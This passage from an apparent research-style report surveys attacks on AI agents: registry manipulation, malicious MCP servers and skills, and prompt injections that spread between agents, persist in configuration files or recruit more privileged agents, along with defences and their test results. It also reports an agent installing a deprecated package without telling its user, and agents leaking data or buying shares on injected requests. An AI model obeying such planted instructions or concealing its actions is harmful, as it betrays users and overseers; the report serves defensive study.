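The 86% figure does not mean that the copies won 86% of searches, because a copy can beat its original and still rank below every competitor. The researchers therefore also ranked each copy against the top 20 skills in its category. Half of any 20 skills are in the top ten whatever their wording, so that is roughly the rate to expect without the added text:

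| Position in results | Expected without added text | Text tuned to the same embedding model | Text tuned to a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | about 15% | 56% | 14% to 24% |
| Top 5 | about 25% | 65% | 24% to 28% |
| Top 10 | about 50% | 80% | 50% to 62% |

The effect was large when the software could try many wordings and see the score for each. Text tuned to a different model gained much less, sometimes almost nothing. A registry that keeps its scores private may therefore be harder to manipulate, although attackers can still see the order of results.

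Popularity offers only partial protection. When the researchers used the full formula and gave each copy an average number of downloads, the copies won 74.14% of comparisons. In a test based on ClawHub's 50 newest skills, copies with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but 40% an hour later, probably because the genuine skills had gained downloads.

A second experiment tested which skill an agent would choose. The researchers added one sentence to a skill's description, leaving its function unchanged, and offered an agent both the original and the altered version. They tested four kinds of sentence: exaggerated claims about the skill's ability, urging to use it, claims of recent maintenance, and assurances of its security. Each of four models made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills with five user requests per skill for each kind of sentence. On average, the models chose the altered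 version 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Exaggeration and urging were the most effective.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, boasts had little effect on the better models, but the businesses differed in what they offered. In the skill-selection experiments, the two skills did the same job, so even a slight preference for one description could determine which one the agent chose. Choosing the altered version did no harm in itself because it worked equally well, but it would if the attacker had added something malicious or did so later. The researchers ran the search and selection experiments separately, so their results do not show what share of users an attacker would reach.

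### Incidents and surveys, September 2025 to November 2026

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was a copy of one that Postmark, an email service, maintains on GitHub. A developer published the copy under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious packages, lists the same version.

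Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. The fifteen clean versions therefore reassured users even though the package had hardly any history. Koi instead describes the case as a betrayal of trust built up over many releases, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

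Koi estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. That 20% is a guess, and Koi names no affected organisation. The Hacker News (2025) put the total at 1,643 downloads, which fits Koi's weekly figure if the package was available for only a week or two. The number of downloads is not the number of users, because one company can download a package many times and automated systems download packages too. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

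In February 2026, researchers disclosed a wave of malicious skills on ClawHub, called ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* reports that Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and subsequent reports raised the total to 1,184. One attacker was responsible for 354 of them. One group of skills installed a backdoor disguised as an Apple software update, and a weather skill stole keys for online services. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that malicious skills on ClawHub often had professional documentation and harmless-looking names. These figures do not measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

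In October 2026, the security company OX Security published a survey of 15,465 MCP server listings in five registries and described the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed to The Hacker News. OX found no vetting by the registries, but its published figures cover where servers run and don't include a count of malicious ones. The listings led to 5,095 different hostnames (server addresses). About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

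Registering a tool provider's expired domain is an unusually easy way for an attacker to impersonate that provider. The new owner receives requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and can obtain a valid TLS certificate for the domain. OX reports that 15.6% of hostnames led to servers outside the United States. That may matter to a company with rules about where its data goes, but it is not evidence of an attack.

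In the most recent case, from November 2026, attackers published two fake MCP servers on GitHub, presenting them as tools for traders to check their activity on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes the findings of Apiiro, a software security company. On Windows, each server installed one program that steals credentials and another that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers' addresses.

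The programs started before the agent called its first tool, so a request to approve that call would have come too late. The attackers also faked the servers' popularity. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the operation's projects, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch created for the purpose. One of the operation's projects came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried.

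Apiiro calculated that the attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 since February, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) says that only two of the operation's 36 live projects were MCP servers, and that the others included trading bots and wallet tools, so the total doesn't show how much the MCP servers stole. Apiiro published no count of victims. GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

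### Mostly ordinary malware

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* distinguishes malicious code in a skill from malicious instructions that the agent reads and follows. This distinction also applies to MCP servers. The Postmark impostor and the fake exchange servers relied on ordinary code, as did a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health tracker, which The Hacker News reported in February 2026. In the Postmark case, the model called a tool to send an email and the email arrived, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have done the same.

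ClawHavoc is harder to classify because the counts in *ASTELD* do not separate skills that misled the agent from skills that carried ordinary malware. *ASTELD* argues that a malicious skill can work entirely through natural language, with no suspicious code for a scanner to find. Saha and colleagues cite work by Trend Micro on OpenClaw skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, a conventional program that steals data from Macs.

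The publicly documented cases are mostly ordinary malware distributed through registries. Attackers have good reason to prefer malware, since code runs the same way whatever model the victim uses. However, the public record may undercount attacks that use misleading text. Malware that steals data leaves files and network connections for investigators to find, while an agent that obeyed a bad instruction may leave only a normal-looking tool call. Experiments on tool descriptions show that such attacks can work, but there is little public evidence of how often they have harmed anyone through a registry.

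### Verified publisher names

A registry could require publishers to prove they control a company's web domain before using its name. This would probably have prevented the Postmark impersonation, because the developer did not work for Postmark and could not have proved control of its domain. Checking only that he was a real person would not have helped, because according to Koi, he used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

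ThreatRoundup advises users to install MCP servers only from the vendor's own GitHub organisation or from a registry with verified publishers. This rule would have excluded the fake exchange servers, whose stars and apparent activity made them look established. It is easy to follow for a well-known company's tool, but many useful servers come from individual developers whose names users may not recognise.

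Registries also have to repeat verification, because one that checked a publisher's domain only once would keep trusting it after the domain expired and someone else bought it. A verified publisher can still release harmful code, deliberately or after an intruder takes over its account. OX points out that when a server runs on the publisher's own computers, the running code can differ entirely from the code in the public repository, so even a careful review of the repository may examine the wrong program.

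### Automated scanning

Scanners have caught real attacks. Koi's software flagged the Postmark package because its behaviour changed in version 1.0.16. Such a change is a good sign of trouble when a package has just added a new email recipient. But Koi sells this kind of detection, and one success does not show how many malicious packages its software misses.

Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences. The best scanner flagged about 61% of the skills that they thought deserved a closer look, and the worst flagged about 22%.

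The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern, including one about privacy or money, whether or not its author meant harm, so these rates of 39% to 78% do not measure how much malware the scanners missed. The rates also come from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, and the rates for the whole registry may differ. Still, a clean result from one of these scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe, and Xiong and Zhang concluded that a majority vote among the three was not reliable either.

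Scanners for MCP servers can also err by flagging almost everything. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers risky, warnings the study described as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The results differ partly because "risky" can mean anything from being able to delete files, which a file management tool needs to do, to stealing them.

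Scanners also miss code distributed outside the registries they monitor. The fake exchange servers ran straight from GitHub, so a scanner that monitors npm or PyPI, its Python equivalent, would not have examined them. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a software-security foundation, recommends dependency scanning and running outside software in an environment with limited access to files and the network. These limits can contain malicious code that scanners miss, but they would not have stopped the Postmark theft by themselves, because an email server needs permission to send email.

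### Pinned versions that still change

A hash of an approved tool description does not detect changes to the server's code. To control the code, a company can pin the server, which means setting its software to install one exact version and ignore later ones. Pinning a clean version of the Postmark package would have prevented the theft, but anyone who first installed and pinned the package after 17 September would have kept the malicious line. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, says a clean history does not guarantee that a package will stay clean, and advises companies to review a package before adopting it, pin it, and review it again before each update.

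Pinning a server to a fixed release does not necessarily pin its dependencies, the other packages it uses. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found that a pinned server in the company's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled encryption.

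The launcher program caused the changes because it installed the right version of the server but ignored the project's list of exact dependency versions. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever dependency versions the public registry then offered. It had built the same release 19 times, roughly once every two days. An attacker who takes over a popular dependency may be able to keep a malicious version online for only minutes or hours, but frequent rebuilding gives that version more chances to be installed.

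Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attack in which someone published malicious versions of 18 npm packages. The compromised packages were indirect dependencies of MCP's official TypeScript SDK, so a developer could have been exposed without choosing to install them.

Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each new installation or build. The sample is small and not random, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different.

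Freezing a server's packages reliably prevents them from changing between launches. Corelight froze five servers by installing them once from a list that fixed the version and hash of every dependency, then launching the installed copy directly with updates turned off. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed. But frozen software also misses security fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone has to keep checking for known flaws and updating the list, as Lagermann does each night for the servers he maintains.

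### Coding agents that choose from memory

All these checks depend on someone looking for a server in a registry or on a site like GitHub. A coding agent may skip the search and install a package whose name its model learned in training. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes Glow Labs research on sessions in which an agent suggested or installed an abandoned MCP server. The package name seems to have come from the model's training data in 98% of these sessions, and the user had asked for the old package by name in the other 2%.

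The 98% figure shows that the choice of an abandoned server usually starts with the model, not the user. It does not measure how often agents make this choice, because Glow Labs studied only sessions in which they had. The researchers saw this behavior with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In one example, the agent passed over GitHub's current server and chose an old sample server from Anthropic, even though the sample's repository warned that it would receive no more security updates.

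A registry entry can be dangerous even if no one planted malicious code in it. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers, the worst of which lets a prompt injection run any command on the developer's computer through a tool meant for web browsing. The maintainers said they would not fix that flaw because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. People and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, but as with Postmark, the download count does not measure how many people are at risk.

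Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, got a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Coding tools could use ordinary software to block abandoned packages, but this would protect only users of tools that did so. Bishop Fox recommends that companies keep an internal registry of reviewed servers. If the company's systems block installation from anywhere else, an agent that remembers an old package name cannot install it.

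## Instructions hidden in messages between agents

A company that installs only vetted servers can still let an attacker's text into its systems, because its agents read guest reviews, support tickets and web pages. Suppose a review of a Lisbon hotel contains a planted instruction to collect travellers' passport numbers. The hotel agent's model reads the review during a room search and follows the instruction. The agent doesn't have the traveller's number, so it marks the task as needing more input and requests the number from the orchestrator.

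The orchestrator receives only a question from the agent it hired about the booking it requested, not the review itself. The question looks ordinary because hotels often need passport details. An identity check would catch an impostor falsely claiming authority but not this message, which does come from the hotel agent. The hotel agent's model has also reworded the instruction, so a filter that would have caught it in the review may miss it in the question.

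### Why agents check each other's messages less strictly

Developers usually put filters where outside text enters a system, so the filters don't check messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that reads a planted instruction in a tool result and approves a request it should have refused. The orchestrator forwards the approval without checking the request itself, because that was the compliance agent's job.

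Paul and Nandy built a laboratory system of six agents that analyse financial documents, and ran it on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They tried 14 kinds of attack in 50 versions each. Every agent had a system prompt telling it to reject unauthorised requests, but instructions in messages between agents still succeeded in 31% of attempts, and instructions in tool results in 43%. These figures use the most vulnerable model for each kind of attack, so a typical rate would be lower.

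The models in this test therefore did not obey other agents more readily than they obeyed tools, though the attacks differed too much for a fair comparison. Internal messages may be more dangerous mainly because of which agents read them. An agent that reads web pages may have few permissions, while the agent that makes payments or deletes files may take requests only from other agents. Its developer may think this restriction protects it.

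### Two simulations from 2024

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a planted instruction can make each agent pass it on to the next, like a computer virus. They simulated an application in which one agent reads an email, PDF or web page and others, such as a summarizer and an editor, work on the result in turn. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the message history, instructions that did not copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying instructions got further, although they succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history.

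The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed to act or miscopied the instruction, which protected it only by accident.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs. They started the infection by overwriting one agent's instructions. It reached every agent in about 5 turns when the town had 10 agents, and in about 11 turns when it had 50. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, which recalled only three memories at a time and favoured those that a model had scored as important. When the planted text was not written to manipulate its own importance score, the infection died out within about three turns.

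*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. In each round, the agents paired up at random. One agent in each pair asked a question about an image from its album, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the agents had the image and were producing harmful text.

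The spread follows a simple model of an epidemic. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, *β* the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects its partner, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term counts new infections and is divided by 2 because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. The second counts recoveries. If *β* is at most 2*γ*, the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, however few agents had the image at first. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the population, so if every exposure infects and no agent recovers, a billion agents take only about 14 more rounds than a million.

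These assumptions favour the attacker. One image worked on every agent because all of them ran the same model, and their only task was to chat with strangers and share pictures. Agents from different makers, each with a job to do, would probably spread it much less well. Still, Gu and colleagues stated the condition for stopping an outbreak but knew of no practical defence that meets it.

### A remote agent that keeps asking

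Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who controls a remote agent and can adapt during a conversation. In its demonstrations, a financial assistant used A2A to delegate a request for market news to the attacker's research assistant. Before finishing the task, the research assistant sent follow-up messages with its own requests, a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling.

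In the first demonstration, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its user's earlier conversation, its system prompt and a list of its tools. In the second, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The research assistant also delivered the news summary, which is probably all the user would have seen in an ordinary chat window.

Unit 42 built both systems for the demonstration, gives no success rate, and had not seen the attack in real use. It says any protocol that keeps a conversation's history allows the same attack, so it does not blame a flaw in A2A. It thinks MCP servers give an attacker fewer opportunities because they generally handle each call separately and have no model to adapt the attack. Palo Alto Networks sells products that defend against such attacks, but the demonstrations support its narrower point that an honest agent may treat a hired agent's questions as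 part of the job.

### Reaching an agent that never reads outside text

A planted instruction often stops at the first agent. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tested two known attacks on three open-source multi-agent frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. The attacks had succeeded in 37% to 77% of trials against single agents, but neither produced a harmful action in any of the frameworks. In LangManus, the browsing agent could be fooled by a planted command to delete a file, but the command did not reach the agent that could delete the file.

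The researchers then worked out which agent passes work to which, and wrote the attack instruction so that each agent on the way to the target would take it for part of its own task. The target agent could run commands on the computer and accepted messages only from other agents. The researchers tested 180 combinations of framework, layout, model, workload and goal, running each 50 times. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

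The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the combination. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable model and GPT-4o the least. The choice of framework made little difference. Layouts in which a central agent relays messages to the others were more vulnerable than chains, where each extra agent had a chance to reword or drop the instruction. When the researchers sent the instruction everywhere without using the layout, harmful actions succeeded in less than 10% of runs in most combinations.

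Keeping the layout secret was little help, because Liang and colleagues could reconstruct it quite accurately from the system's answers to their questions. An attacker would need to see those answers, which is possible with a public service but probably not with a company's internal agents. An outsider who can only plant text on a web page would have to guess the layout or learn it some other way.

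Liang and colleagues also attacked local copies of two real applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. They allowed up to ten rounds of revising the attack in each scenario and needed four on average, so the 85% success rate applies to a persistent attacker rather than a single attempt. Two attacks failed because the planted text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. The third failed because the agent's input was mostly numbers, which left little room for an instruction.

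### Infection that survives a restart

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text could copy itself between agents running OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose users get skills from ClawHub. The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated test network, where a relay replaced the chat services that connect real agents.

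An attack counted as successful only if three things happened. The victim had to save the instruction in its own configuration file, carry out the harmful step after a restart, and then pass the instruction on during an ordinary conversation. The infected agent could try three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time. Over 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with large differences between models:

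| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The attack succeeded most often when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill (82%), compared with sending the instruction directly (55%) or sharing a link to it (51%). Direct messages also became less effective as they spread, because each model reworded them and a firm order gradually became a vague suggestion. In chains of up to five further agents, direct messages reached three on average, while malicious skills, whose text stays the same, reached 4.8.

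Zhang and colleagues blame both the usual failure to separate strangers' messages from the owner's instructions and the way OpenClaw loads its configuration files. At every start, OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt without checking who changed them, so an instruction that began as a stranger's message returns as one of the agent's own rules. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the planted text was still there after five restarts.

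Zhang and colleagues project that such an infection could spread to about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents even if all of them ran Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. They assume that agents mix evenly, that each meets five others per cycle, and that owners clean up only 5% of infections per cycle. They expect slower spread in practice because people would notice some of the requests and other messages would compete for the agents' attention.

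Little other research covers attacks that last this long. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

A much smaller set of tests from October 2026 shows that instructions and secrets do not always spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* describes a group chat of Llama 3 8B agents, built with the open-source framework AutoGen, in which one agent held a secret. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In one case the agent revealed it, but the two other agents did not repeat it.

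The same experimenters built a small hierarchy of agents from Google's sample code for A2A, again with Llama 3 8B. A single request for a confidential key failed in all five runs, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. They ran each test only a few times on a small, old model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the effect of repetition matches what Zhang and colleagues found with retries.

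### How ServiceNow agents recruited more privileged ones

In November 2025, AppOmni described how an instruction could move between agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product. Unlike in the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, the attacker does not pretend to be anyone else. If a Now Assist agent cannot finish a task alone, the platform can find another agent to help. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join one team and can discover one another, often without the administrator realising it.

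Aaron Costello of AppOmni created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. That user planted an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

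ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the attack. The access controls did not stop it either, because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the person who started the interaction. Here that person was the administrator, so the agent that read the instruction acted on it with the administrator's rights, even though the instruction came from someone who could not have opened the restricted ticket.

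ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk (also reported by The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni gives no success rate and names no victim, and on 19 November it launched a product to detect such behaviour (AppOmni, 2025). Even so, the case is stronger evidence than a purpose-built demonstration, because Costello used the agents supplied with ServiceNow's product and its default discovery settings. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) demonstrates a related attack in laboratory systems, where one planted instruction makes several agents under an orchestrator cooperate in leaking data.

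### Labelling and signing messages

A developer can label each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so that the receiver does not mistake it for a request from the user. Lee and Tiwari found that labeling alone reduced attack success by only 5%. The label on the passport question would correctly name the hotel agent, so the orchestrator would have no reason to refuse.

Labels worked much better when combined with other measures. Adding an instruction never to alter the user's request cut the success rate to 3%, and adding special marks to other agents' text cut it to zero. But the marks had also stopped every attack when used alone, until the researchers wrote one aimed at them, which succeeded 76% of the time. Lee and Tiwari wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may defeat the labels too.

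Paul and Nandy used a stronger form of labelling. Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a provenance record, which lists the agent that wrote the message, the task behind it and the agents that contributed earlier. They tested this and three other defences, first separately and then together:

| Defence | Success through tool results | Success through messages between agents | Success in manipulating the orchestrator's coordination |
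|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and provenance | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around every agent | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that all four defenses together reduced the overall success rate of attacks, including those through user input, from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results for the separate categories average about 3.2%, so one of the figures must be slightly off, but the reduction is large either way.

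The fall from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy say that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, which is true of a message that an outsider slips into the channel. But a misled agent holds a genuine key and signs whatever its model writes, as the hotel agent would sign the passport question. Either the provenance records caused most of the fall, or many of the test messages lacked a valid signature. In the second case, the defence would be much less effective against a misled agent.

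A provenance record could help with the passport question by showing that the hotel agent had just read guest reviews. The orchestrator's software could then refuse to release passport details in response to any message with outside text in its history. This rule would also block legitimate requests, because almost everything a hotel agent does involves outside text.

### Treating other agents' output as untrusted

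The most direct defense is to filter messages from other agents as strictly as web pages. Paul and Nandy put a filter around every agent to check the format and length of each message and look for instructions. With the filter, the success rate of attacks through tool results fell from 43% to 9.5%, but attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, even though the filter examined those messages too. Perhaps one agent's instructions to another look too much like normal work for a filter to distinguish them.

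The filter added a negligible delay of about 12 milliseconds each time, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. A task involved about 15 messages between agents. If this 2.3% rate applies to each message independently, roughly three in ten harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

Developers can also tell the model to treat other agents' messages as data. Zhang and colleagues tested four of their five models with warnings that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and rules that specifically protected the configuration files lowered it to 37%. Once the planted text was in those files, the model read the warning and the attack together and often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

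Restricting the form of messages may be more reliable, as with a currency converter that can return only a number. One of the attacks on TradingAgents failed because the input was mostly numerical. An orchestrator that accepted only fixed fields from a hotel agent would never receive the planted question, but it would also miss a genuine question about late arrival.

### Fresh authorization for sensitive actions

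Even a reasonable request from another agent may not be enough authority to act on. Palo Alto Networks recommends that the software pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to approve it through a channel that no model can influence, such as a push notification. In the company's second demonstration, the user would have seen a purchase of ten shares after asking only for news. The company also proposes comparing each message with the user's original request and ending conversations that stray from it, but gives no test results for either measure.

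AppOmni advises ServiceNow customers to require supervision for tools that change records or send email. With supervision, an administrator who had asked only to categorise a ticket could have stopped an agent from copying a different ticket. AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into small teams, so that a misled agent cannot recruit a powerful one.

Limits on an agent's tools can be firmer if ordinary software enforces them. When Paul and Nandy gave each agent only the tools for its role, no attack in their tests got an agent to use a tool outside that role. The success rate of attacks sent through messages stayed at 31%, because a misled agent could still misuse the tools it had.

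Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the harmful action does not necessarily stop the infection. When they restricted which commands OpenClaw could run, none of the harmful steps worked, but the instruction still entered the configuration file in 75% of trials and spread further in 70%. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose contents disappear after each session, stopped the worm completely because the actual file never changed. OpenClaw offers this option, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had it switched on.

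### Detecting infected agents

Some defences monitor the whole group of agents and intervene when one seems to be spreading an attack. T-Guard, a prototype by Liang and colleagues, compares what an agent saw with what it reported and restricts agents it rates as untrustworthy. In tests that used only Magentic-One with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from about 48% to 5%. Liang and colleagues say it blocked 94.8% of attacks, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed without T-Guard, which were about half of the total. T-Guard also wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless inputs and reduced the system's throughput by 8%.

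*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector should distinguish an attacker's agent from an infected one, an honest agent that the attacker's agent has misled. Cutting off the attacker's agent is not enough if infected agents keep repeating what it told them. After three rounds of messages, attacks succeeded more often when the defense targeted only the attacker's agents than when it also treated infected ones. The difference was 11% for attacks through poisoned memory and 30% for attacks through malicious tools.

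INFA-Guard represents the agents and their messages as a network and tracks how each agent's replies change from round to round to detect attackers and infected agents. Because an infection must come from a neighbour, it treats an apparently infected agent with only healthy neighbours as a probable false alarm. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of a healthy agent. Infected agents stay in place, but a language model removes harmful content from their replies.

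The experimenters tested it on groups running GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. The attack success rate here is the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers, common sense | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| Misleading answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
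| Misleading answers, mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

INFA-Guard reduced the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points. It matched or beat the six other defences in every case except malicious tools on Qwen3-235B, where AgentSafe held the rate to 0.3%. INFA-Guard also worked in larger groups without retraining, though the gain was smaller. With 50 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 9.2%, compared with 17.3% without a defence.

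INFA-Guard increased the text that the models read by only 7.2% and the text they wrote by only 9.3%. Preparing the detector is a larger burden, because it must first be trained on examples in which someone has labelled the attacking and infected agents. In three of the five tests, some agents argued for wrong answers to quiz questions, which is quite different from a false work request between a hotel agent and an orchestrator.

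To use INFA-Guard, an operator must be able to read every agent's messages and replace any agent. A company can do that with its own agents, but a traveller's orchestrator has no such control over a hotel company's systems. INFA-Guard also has to observe at least one round of messages before it can identify a threat, so it would detect the threat too late if the orchestrator sent the passport number in its first reply.

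## How one compromised hub misleads many honest agents

Suppose each agent that reads a planted instruction has an 80% chance of accepting it and passing it on. In a chain, the fifth agent accepts the instruction only about 33% of the time, because all four agents before it must have accepted it too. If a hub shows the instruction to all five agents directly, each has an 80% chance of accepting it, including the fifth.

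An attacker who controls a hub may not need to plant an instruction to mislead agents, because a false registry entry or a bad recommendation from a mediator looks like the ordinary service they rely on.

### The same average with a much worse extreme

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of misleading each of 100 agents, and that each attempt is independent of the others. On average, one agent goes wrong. Now suppose that all 100 rely on one registry, which the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising, and that they believe whatever it returns. The average is still one, but the possible outcomes are very different:

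| | 100 independent 1% chances | One hub with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that go wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none go wrong | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more go wrong | less than one in a million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 go wrong | effectively zero | 1% |

On most days the hub is the better arrangement, since nothing goes wrong 99% of the time. Whether it is better overall depends on whether misleading many agents at once does more harm than misleading the same number separately. If each misled agent costs its user 50 euros and does no other harm, the two arrangements cost the same in the long run. But the hub can do more harm if it leaves a hundred guests stranded in one town on the same night, because the town may not have enough spare beds, even if it could easily have housed one guest at a time.

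Relying on a hub also weakens backups. If two agents each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an orchestrator that consults both gets two wrong answers once in 10,000 times. If the errors come from a registry that both agents use, it gets two wrong answers once in 100 times, so consulting the second agent doesn't reduce the risk.

The equal 1% chances are an assumption, and in practice either could be higher. Attackers have more to gain from a hub, so they will probably try harder to break into it. But a hub's operator can afford better security than most of its users can, and can fix a flaw for all of them at once.

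### A worked example of a captured mediator

Game theory shows more exactly how much a compromised mediator harms the agents that follow it. The following example uses a standard game called Chicken, with invented payoffs.

Two agents want the last rooms in the cheaper hotel. Each can yield, by asking for half of the rooms, or dare, by asking for all of them. If both dare, the hotel rejects both requests and they get nothing. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff:

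| | Second agent yields | Second agent dares |
|---|---|---|
| First agent yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First agent dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the agents can each choose at random, yielding with probability *p*. The expected payoff is then 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for yielding and 7*p* for daring. The two are equal when *p* = 2/3. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Each agent's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67, and both dare in one case out of nine.

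A mediator can do better. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the relevant idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Formally, for every player, every action *a* that the mediator might recommend to it, and every alternative *b*,

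Σ *P*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0

Here *s* stands for the recommendations to the other players, and the sum covers every possible *s*. *P*(*a*, *s*) is the probability of *a* and *s* together, and *u* is the player's payoff.

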